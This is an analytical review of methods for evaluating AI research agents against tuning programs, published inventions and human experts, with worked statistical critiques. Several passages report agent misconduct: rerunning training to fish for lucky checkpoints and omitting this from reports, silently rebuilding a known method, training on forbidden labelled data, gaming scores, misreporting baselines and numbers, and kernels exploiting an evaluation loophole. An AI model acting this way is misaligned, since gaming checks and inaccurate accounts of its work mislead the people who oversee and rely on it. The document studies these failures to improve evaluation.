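The comparison favoured the classical methods in some ways. People had already decided which settings mattered and what ranges were sensible, whereas an agent can start from the raw script. The language models had no tools for searching papers or documentation, and newer models have overtaken Opus 4.6. But the comparison also favoured the language models in one way, because the 24 hours didn't include the time they took to write their proposals. As with recommender systems, comparing methods at equal budgets shows which one to use in practice. On this task,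 someone who already had a list of settings had little reason to use an agent alone.

### Architecture or tuning in 10,469 experiments

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days designing programs to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each design combined a pretrained network that converts video frames into numbers (the *backbone*), a smaller network that interprets the sequence (the *encoder*), and training settings. The agents settled on V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, with an encoder taken from speech recognition. Li reports that no person had proposed this combination.

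Li grouped 838 experiments by backbone and encoder to find out what the agents' choices contributed. Differences between groups accounted for 94% of the variance in scores, and differences within groups for the other 6%. Li concludes that the agents did genuine architecture search.

The 94% figure covers all the experiments, including the bad ones, so it doesn't show where the agents' improvement came from. Suppose an agent runs 50 experiments with a poor backbone, scoring around 0.55, and 50 with a good one, scoring around 0.90. If scores vary by 0.02 within each group, the backbone explains about 99% of the variance. That would be true even if the agent had picked the good backbone on the first day and spent the other 26 days tuning.

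The figure also depends on how many experiments each group contains. When Li took ten experiments from each group, architecture explained 50% of the variance. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. The agents' most valuable decision was therefore picking the right backbone from a list of six, which a tuning program could also do if its search space included the list.

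Li partly tested this with a random search of 172 experiments. After 50 experiments, the search's best score was 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. (The campaign's official best is 0.9245, so these scores must come from a different measurement.) But the budgets were far from equal, because Li counted the agents' 50 experiments from the date of the last bug fix, when they had already completed more than 7,000 others and had known about V-JEPA 2 for ten days. The best random designs also used V-JEPA 2.

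A different backbone performed best on a second collision dataset, where the 31 experiments came from random search. Li takes this as confirmation that the agents discover architectures suited to the task, but the experiments show that the backbone matters and that finding the best one may not require an agent.

Human debugging was another source of progress. A data error caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on a contaminated test set, and the software had silently ignored some of the agents' choices. As people fixed four bugs over three days, the best recorded score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. Li's contact address is at Orze, the software that ran the experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

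The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because their tasks had different starting points. Karpathy's script already had a good design, so carefully tuning its numbers could achieve a lot. The dashcam task began with an open choice between very different components, and a language model may know from its training that a video backbone suits video. Li let TPE choose only among designs the agents had already tried. To test whether the model's prior knowledge helped, an evaluator could give TPE the same list of components and the same budget as the agents from the first day.

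### A human invention as the yardstick

An agent that beats a tuning program may still have found nothing as useful as what human researchers find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore compared agents with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, in which an agent starts from a strong existing method and tries to develop a new technique for training language models.

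Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch expressed the results as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline, so an agent that returns the baseline unchanged scores 0%, unlike in ResearchGym.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

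Sol's method also made training much slower, so Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time. Suppose a new method leads the baseline by 4 points after 100 training steps, but each step takes twice as long. In the same time, the baseline could do 200 steps and might gain 3 more points, which would leave the new method only 1 point ahead. After this correction, the legitimate part of Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

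Some of the improvement both agents reported was luck, which they deliberately sought by rerunning nearly identical training many times and keeping good results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The reviewers went through the submissions and transcripts and credited only gains from the method itself, treating gains from reruns as outside the task.

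Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that the agents chose the best run separately for each dataset. This inflates a score more than choosing one run for all the datasets. Suppose there are ten runs on four datasets, and each score has independent noise of 1 point. A run's average over the four datasets then has noise of 0.5 points, so the best average is about 0.8 points too high. If the best run is chosen separately for each dataset, each chosen score is about 1.5 points too high, and so is their average.

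Training the submitted method again with several new seeds corrects for such luck even if the agent hid its reruns.

#### Agents that knew the answer

While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the published result.

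Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. ResearchGym's results with hints suggested the same. But a lucky or fragile published score would produce the same pattern, so the conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that other people can get SDPO's full gain from the same starting code.

These later runs also show that the test stops measuring invention once a model has learned about SDPO. Epoch then needs a new method that is unpublished or very recent. The test also covers only one invention, which is a small sample. SDPO might be unusually hard to rediscover, or agents might do better on a problem where each experiment takes less compute. Epoch plans to expand the test and repeat it.

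### Identical agents with different results

Rerunning an agent's finished method shows how lucky its score was, but not whether the agent would find an equally good method on another attempt. To test the latter, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents the same task hundreds of times.

The task was to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could run 40 experiments, and the evaluators scored its final program on a million held-out flights. The score is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

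The main experiment combined three agent programs with two open-weight language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The averages ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. In a comparison of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the largest difference between two such agents would have taken about 66 runs of each.

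The improvement over the starting program was much clearer. The pairings averaged 0.741, compared with 0.715 for the starting program, and every run that followed the rules beat it. A few runs can therefore show that agents improve on a baseline even when they can't show which agent is best.

On flights from the following year, the finished programs kept only a third of this gain, so most of the improvement was specific to the year the agents had worked on. The experiment also had no control arm. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study by Rodrigues and colleagues on similar data, in which advice from a language model added nothing measurable once a classical search started from the same default settings.

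#### Real gains from repeated attempts

Keeping the best of several attempts produced better programs here, and the gain was mostly not due to noise. The typical score rose by 0.0081 with three attempts and by 0.0136 with ten. The evaluators chose the winner on one set of flights and scored it on another, and measurement noise was about a twentieth of the variation between runs. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the agents reran the same method and picked results that were better by chance.

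Someone who needs a flight predictor should run an agent several times and keep the best result, but that result overstates how well the agent usually performs.

Selecting the best run can also favour cheating. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules, for example by training on labelled data that the agent was supposed to use only for checking its work. Without the ten runs, the best score falls from 0.829 to 0.770, while the differences between the pairings' averages hardly change. An evaluator who reports only the best run has to check that run especially carefully.

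Fifty-two runs give a precise average for one task, but they can't show whether the same agent would lead on another. Benchmarks with many tasks give less precise averages for each one, because running every task more than a few times is usually too expensive. Results may also vary more on some tasks than on others, and three runs could be plenty for a task where every agent finds the same solution.

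### Small margins in self-improvement

Noise between runs is a particular problem when an agent tries to improve itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Weco AI had an agent rewrite the code of a research agent 99 times in eight days. The system graded each version on machine-learning and programming tasks and kept it if the grade beat the previous best. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years.

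The 0.778 is probably too high, because it is the best of up to 100 noisy grades. The final agent also contained a patch for a scoring script that had wrongly marked a program as failing every test case if the program failed one. That patch could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents on four outside benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, so at least part of the improvement was real. The clearest result was on a weather-forecasting program, where the final agent and an earlier version found nearly the same improvement with all three seeds, while the human-built agent found a comparable one with at most one seed. But the earlier version beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so it isn't clear that the later rewrites helped.

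Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent was also better at making improvements. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, using three runs of each. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782. They call this inconclusive because the runs varied too much, and more runs would have been too expensive. The original experiment also varied, with seven rewrites accepted the first time but only two and four in two repetitions.

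The same caution applies to their finding that the final agent cheated less. On a separate test of 38 cases, it gamed the score in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent, a difference of about three cases. The original agent gamed the score in 55%, about nine more cases than the final agent, which is stronger evidence of a change.

### Baselines that agents misreport

In the experiments discussed so far, the evaluators measured the baseline themselves. An agent that writes a whole paper runs and reports both the baseline and the new method, so a mistake with either one can make the comparison wrong.

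Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly from US national laboratories. The original scientists proposed the research questions and set conditions for success. A language model then checked each submission against the agent's code and logs. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had certain faults:

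| Model | Misreported baseline | Misleading comparison or conclusion | Numbers that contradict the records | Any integrity failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 4 | 13 | 15 |
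| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 21 | 85 | 114 |

Agents misreported the baseline in 11% of papers, and the three open-weight models accounted for 12 of the 15 cases. The rate may be higher among papers that depend on a baseline, because about half of the research questions were exploratory, such as asking when a method fails. Numbers that contradicted the records were far more common, and some of them could also affect a comparison.

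GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions and also came first in the ranking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with a model from another company. This second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, although the sample is small. The number of failures is less certain because it depends heavily on how strict the judge is.

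#### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand and found that integrity failures more often involved misattributed numbers than invented ones. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

Misattributing a number can easily weaken a baseline. Suppose an agent tests its code with a short run of the baseline, which scores 81.2%, and later trains the baseline fully and gets 84.0%. If the paper compares the new method with 81.2%, the measured gap is 2.8 points too large. The agent did obtain that score, so someone who searches the files for "81.2" will find it and may conclude that the paper is correct. In the hand-checked sample, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

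Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the text around a number matches the experiment the number came from. It certified 85 claims, and people judged 78 of them to be traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. Someone still has to check the rest by opening the logs and finding the run that produced each number.

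## Comparisons with human researchers

An evaluator who doesn't trust published scores can measure how well people do the task. Giving experts the same starting code, hardware and time as the agent produces a new baseline, which avoids outdated references like the six-year-old record AIRS-Bench uses for WinoGrande. But a human score depends on who takes part, how long they work and what tools they have.

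### Two, eight or 32 hours

The best-known comparison of this kind is *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR. It has seven open-ended engineering tasks from machine-learning research, such as making code for graphics processors run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts under the same conditions as the AI agents. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and 1 means matching a strong solution prepared in advance. The experts scored above 0 in 82% of their attempts and matched the prepared solution in 24%.

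Wijk and colleagues compared them with agents running on public models from 2024. The winner depended on how much time each side had in total for a task:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time. An evaluator who compared them only at two hours would have reported that agents were far better than experts at this work, while one who compared them only at 32 hours would have reported the opposite.

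Every expert had planned for eight hours, so the two-hour human score shows what they had reached a quarter of the way through. With a two-hour deadline, they would probably have looked for a quick improvement sooner. The agents' fourfold lead may also be a ratio of small numbers. If, for example, the experts had scored 0.1 after two hours and the agents 0.4, a deadline that raised the experts' score to 0.2 would have cut the lead to twofold.

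No human attempt lasted longer than eight hours, so the 32-hour human score is the best of four eight-hour attempts. Picking the best of four raises the score, but the score leaves out any further progress one person could make by working on the same solution for four days. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Agents and experts given equal hours can also differ in cost and waiting time. The agents were much cheaper per hour than the experts, and short attempts can run in parallel, so 16 computers can finish 32 hours of agent work in two hours. A company deciding whether to replace staff would compare costs, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. In 2024, a comparison at equal cost would have given the agents more hours than the experts, but the agents gained so little from extra time that this might not have changed which side won.

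RE-Bench's human sample is large for the field, but it includes only about ten attempts per task. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of ten attempts has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.06 for the average of all 71. RE-Bench therefore provides better support for a claim about the whole set of tasks than for a claim that agents beat experts on one of them.

The models in this comparison are now two years old. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a measured capability does not go out of date the way a measured limitation does, because later models add to capabilities. By that reasoning, the agents' win at two hours still holds, while the experts' wins at eight and 32 hours describe only the models of 2024.

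Newer experiments, including the wins over human experts that Kirgis and colleagues cite, suggest that the crossover has moved in the agents' favour, at least on tasks with a fixed metric. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026), several agents worked in parallel on using weaker models to train stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison". Limiting the human effort is reasonable, but RE-Bench shows that the result can depend heavily on where the limit is set. To interpret such a win, a reader needs to know how many hours and how much computing power the people used, and the totals for all the agents.

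### How a human score can be too low

Suppose an evaluator hires five programmers through a freelancing website, pays each a flat fee for four hours of work, and gives them an unfamiliar codebase and no AI assistant. They might spend the first two hours installing software and learning what the code does. Because the fee doesn't depend on the result, they have little reason to keep improving the program once it works. All of these conditions lower their scores, so hiring 50 programmers the same way would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

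A human baseline can understate what researchers are able to do, just as an untuned baseline understates what a method can do. An evaluator can reduce this bias by paying a bonus for good results, choosing people who know the subject, and letting them set up the software before the timed work begins.

Whether the human participants in a comparison should have AI tools depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. A comparison with unaided people measures whether an agent could replace the researchers of a few years ago. Most researchers now use AI, so a study of what an agent adds today should compare it with people who have an AI assistant. If the assistant helps, the human score rises and the agent's lead shrinks, even though the agent's own performance hasn't changed.

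In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that the methods often had shortcomings and needed better documentation, and they drew up a checklist for documenting them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a similar standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's.

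Many evaluators leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that test AI models on images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Most of these benchmarks don't test research tasks, and a time limit matters less for a question about a picture than for a day of programming. Still, readers of the 48 reports that gave no time limit can't tell how long people had to answer each question.

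#### The human sample in PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades them on thousands of small requirements. On the three papers used for the human comparison, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's model o1 scored 26.6%. As in RE-Bench, the agent led at first but people later overtook it, here after about 24 hours.

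The 41.4% is based on no more than nine attempts, at three per paper. The best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If scores for attempts at the same paper have a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical attempt would score about 33%, and its lead over o1's reported score would be about 6 points instead of 15. The true variation could be larger or smaller, and three attempts per paper are too few to measure it well.

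Three papers are also a small sample of the benchmark's 20. An agent that later scores 45% on all 20 hasn't necessarily outperformed the people, because the other 17 may be easier or harder. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare the agent with people on the same three papers, using the same rule for choosing among attempts.

### Authors who grade an agent's answer

Experts in RE-Bench and PaperBench worked towards a score that someone else had defined. Open-ended research has no such score, because choosing what to measure is part of the work. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers grade agents' answers to the questions in those papers, a method they call *shadow evaluation*.

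One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model has seen, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. These are the marks for the agents' papers:

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
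| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Judges' confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents had more trouble testing ideas than coming up with them. The judges found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up quickly. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tables question, the agent dismissed six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

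An agent that drops an idea after one weak test makes the same mistake as a researcher who reports an untuned baseline.

The agents also had a reviewing program, which had access only to the finished paper. In about 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human judges later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the program recognised poor work or rejected everything, because both papers deserved rejection.

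The human judging has the same problem to some extent, because the judges graded no paper that a person had written on the same question in six days. Their marks therefore don't show how far the agents were behind a human researcher with the same time. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. The judges also knew which papers came from agents. A fairer comparison would give a few researchers six days to work on the question and use judges who don't know which papers the agents wrote.

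Even blind reviewers often disagree. In both 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Marks of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far enough from the borderline that such disagreement probably wouldn't have changed either paper's outcome.

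More time might not have helped the agents. Kirgis and colleagues extended the five-day deadline by a day after both agents had submitted papers that fell short of their own standard, yet each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. This argument is weaker for a third run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the tables question with different control software. The agent made many of the same mistakes, but more money could have helped it. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

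The experiment had only two questions, too few to show how often agents would fail. Before seeing any results, twelve of the collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Two rejections are consistent with that forecast, which implies a 49% chance of two failures (0.7 × 0.7) if the questions were independent. The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the count because they recurred across two models and two control programs. However, the experiment did not include Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic restricts its use for frontier AI research.

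### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, the group behind InnovationEval, has also tested agents on its own everyday work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to an agent.

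A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and failed the ones that matter, so the score doesn't mean that it can do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Chandak and colleagues found that the same kind of error had led to understated scores for language models before training. Anyone who used GPT-6 Astra's results as a baseline would have underrated the models it tested.

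In November, Hong tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But two Anthropic models matched a contractor's work on one task, analysing a data centre. An evaluator could therefore report that AI had or had not reached human level on that task, depending on whether the baseline was a contractor or an employee.

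Epoch's standard describes good work rather than measuring what its employees produce. People also submit first drafts that need correcting. If graders who didn't know who had done each piece of work gave Epoch's staff an average of 92%, Fable 5.2 would be 10 points behind them instead of 18. Grading some human work this way would also show whether the graders were stricter with the models.

The set of tasks can change too. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it hides progress towards automating the whole job. If a model scores 60% on five tasks and 100% on a sixth, removing the sixth lowers its average from 67% to 60%. A measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should include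 the solved tasks and weight every task by the hours it takes.

### A laboratory's own past progress

The human baseline for claims about the speed of AI research is often a laboratory's rate of progress before AI did much of the work. Measurements against this baseline have given different results for Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

 DeepMind assessed its own research, while METR assessed Anthropic's.

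In October, Google DeepMind said in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

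The index alone can't confirm that explanation. Suppose the new model scores 3 points above the trend. If the additional computing power added 3 points, AI assistance may have added nothing, but if it added only 1, AI assistance could account for the other 2. As a control, DeepMind would need an estimate of what the same computing power would have achieved without AI assistance.

A steady rate of progress doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and a laboratory may have needed AI's help to keep up its old rate. Using the past trend as the baseline assumes that people alone would have continued at the same rate.

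*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he was speaking to the *Financial Times* and that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

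The two statements could both be true. AI may have helped with many parts of the work without much shortening the whole process, or its contribution may have grown with the models released after Argon. But Kavukcuoglu's statement is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's explanation of Argon's score if both refer to the same gains. The number of releases doesn't settle the matter, because a company can quickly release several versions of one model without improving capabilities any faster. The October finding is better evidence because it at least compares progress with a stated trend, though it may already be out of date.

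METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, and Mowshowitz reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If so, progress without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5 times the old rate, and other causes, such as more computing power, could explain up to half of the increase. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

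The two companies' results come from different assessors, who used different measures of capability and different reference periods, so the difference between the results doesn't establish that Anthropic has automated more of its research. To compare the companies, someone would have to apply the same measure and reference period to both, and estimate how much each company's computing power had grown.

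## Cases in which a claimed record was corrected

In 2025, Sakana AI, Google DeepMind and an OpenAI executive each announced that an AI system had beaten an existing result. Outsiders found problems with all three claims, but only one was based on faulty results.

### Faster programs for graphics processors

A *kernel* is a small program that does one step of a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. Most researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a free software library, but specialists can sometimes write faster ones. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that rewrites PyTorch code as new kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x".

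In KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, the baseline was the running time of each task's PyTorch code. A new kernel counted as correct if its output matched that of the PyTorch code on test inputs. Its speed-up was the PyTorch code's running time divided by its own, so a kernel that took 2 milliseconds instead of 10 scored 5.

An outside user on Twitter tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had cheated. A flaw in the evaluation code let some kernels avoid the check for correct output. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) credit the user in *The AI CUDA Engineer* and say the flaw affected "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage can badly distort an average, because a kernel that skips its work can show almost any speed-up. If nine valid kernels have a speed-up of 1.2 and an invalid one has a speed-up of 100, the mean is about 11. Sakana apologised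 within days. In the statement, which Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company added that its system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised revised results.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision in September, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with loopholes. This was a new run with newer language models, so it doesn't show how much the February results were overstated. However, the February paper gives a median speed-up of only 1.34 over all 250 tasks, so "10 to 100 times" described only a few kernels.

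Some of the improvement was real. On a stricter set of tasks, the newer version produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. On some simple operations, though, the advantage shrank when the input shape changed.

#### The slow reference program

The PyTorch code was also often slow, and repairing the correctness check did not fix that. Six days before Sakana's launch, METR had described KernelBench's reference programs as "naive PyTorch" in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) and removed 45 of the 250 tasks as flawed. Sakana's researchers knew of this work but kept the original tasks to compare their results with earlier ones.

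PyTorch has a built-in compiler that often makes code faster. On layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales a network's numbers, Sakana's kernel was 7.84 times as fast as plain PyTorch but only 0.69 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. Even if the kernel was correct, turning on the compiler would have given a user faster code.

But compiled PyTorch is sometimes a slower baseline than plain PyTorch. On the simplest tasks, Sakana's median speed-up was 1.13 against plain PyTorch and 2.53 against compiled PyTorch, so compiling had often made the code slower. A fair evaluator would use whichever version was faster on each task.

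Even the faster version of a reference program can be wasteful. Sakana's kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was about 57 times as fast as either version. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other matrix. One would expect a speed-up this large if the reference program multiplied out all the zeros.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *KernelBench-Verified*. They tested kernels on more varied inputs and turned on a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication with a negligible loss of accuracy. With both changes, the average speed-up of the best model they tested, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

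On tasks that chain several operations together, the faster reference caused nearly all of the drop in GPT-5.5's average. It lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the stricter tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then lowered it to 0.90. An evaluator who had fixed only the loopholes in the tests would still have concluded that the model beat PyTorch.

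The 0.88 may slightly understate the model's ability, because the model wrote its kernels without knowing they would be compared with a faster reference. Its kernels were still faster on about half of the tasks, so someone who kept PyTorch for the other half would save time overall. METR scores agents this way, counting any failed attempt as a speed-up of 1. With speed-ups of 2 and 0.5 on two tasks, the ordinary geometric mean is 1.0, but METR's rule gives 1.41. METR's figure of 1.81 for o3-mini, a much older model, is therefore not comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.88.

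*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later used Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels as a baseline for a new agent. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers chose the fastest kernel that was marked as correct and neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch. Without this check, any fake kernels among the top speed-ups would have made the new agent look worse than it was.

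### Forty-eight multiplications

The school method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks and using Strassen's method twice, once on the blocks and once within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

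In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, had found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. The company described Strassen's method as the best previously known "in this setting". But Shmuel Winograd had already reached 48 in 1968, using this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

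Here the a's come from a row of the first matrix and the b's from a column of the second. The left side takes two multiplications and the right side takes three, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so one can calculate each product once and reuse it. Each of the 16 entries then needs two new products, or 32 in all. The four rows and four columns need two each, which adds 16 for a total of 48.

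The identity works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, because multiplying out the brackets produces b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 multiplications for numbers that also allow division by 2. Complex numbers meet both conditions. cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) had mentioned Winograd's 48 three years before AlphaEvolve, and *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of mathematical software, pointed out Waksman's 46. AlphaEvolve's method therefore used two more multiplications than Waksman's for someone who only wants to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers.

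The order of multiplication matters when the entries are themselves matrices, as they are when people apply these methods to larger problems. To multiply two 16-by-16 matrices, one can divide each into sixteen 4-by-4 blocks, use the method on the blocks, and then use it again to multiply each pair of blocks. This takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications with AlphaEvolve's method and 2,401 with Strassen's. Winograd's and Waksman's methods fail at the first step, because AB and BA usually differ when A and B are matrices. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, which take five such rounds, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

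| Method for 4-by-4 matrices | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Yes | None |
| Strassen, used twice | 49 | Yes | None |
| Winograd | 48 | No | None |
| Waksman | 46 | No | Division by 2 |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Yes | Only arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Yes | Division by 2 and a square root of −1 |

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program, had already reached 47, so even among methods that work on blocks, AlphaEvolve's result is a record only for some kinds of number.

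AlphaEvolve was still the first to use fewer than 49 multiplications for complex 4×4 matrices with a method that also works on blocks. Later papers added the missing condition by describing the result as 48 "non-commutative" multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses the challenge of reaching 47, specifies that each multiplication must combine a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum from the second. Winograd's a₁ + b₂ mixes entries from the two matrices, so this rule excludes it.

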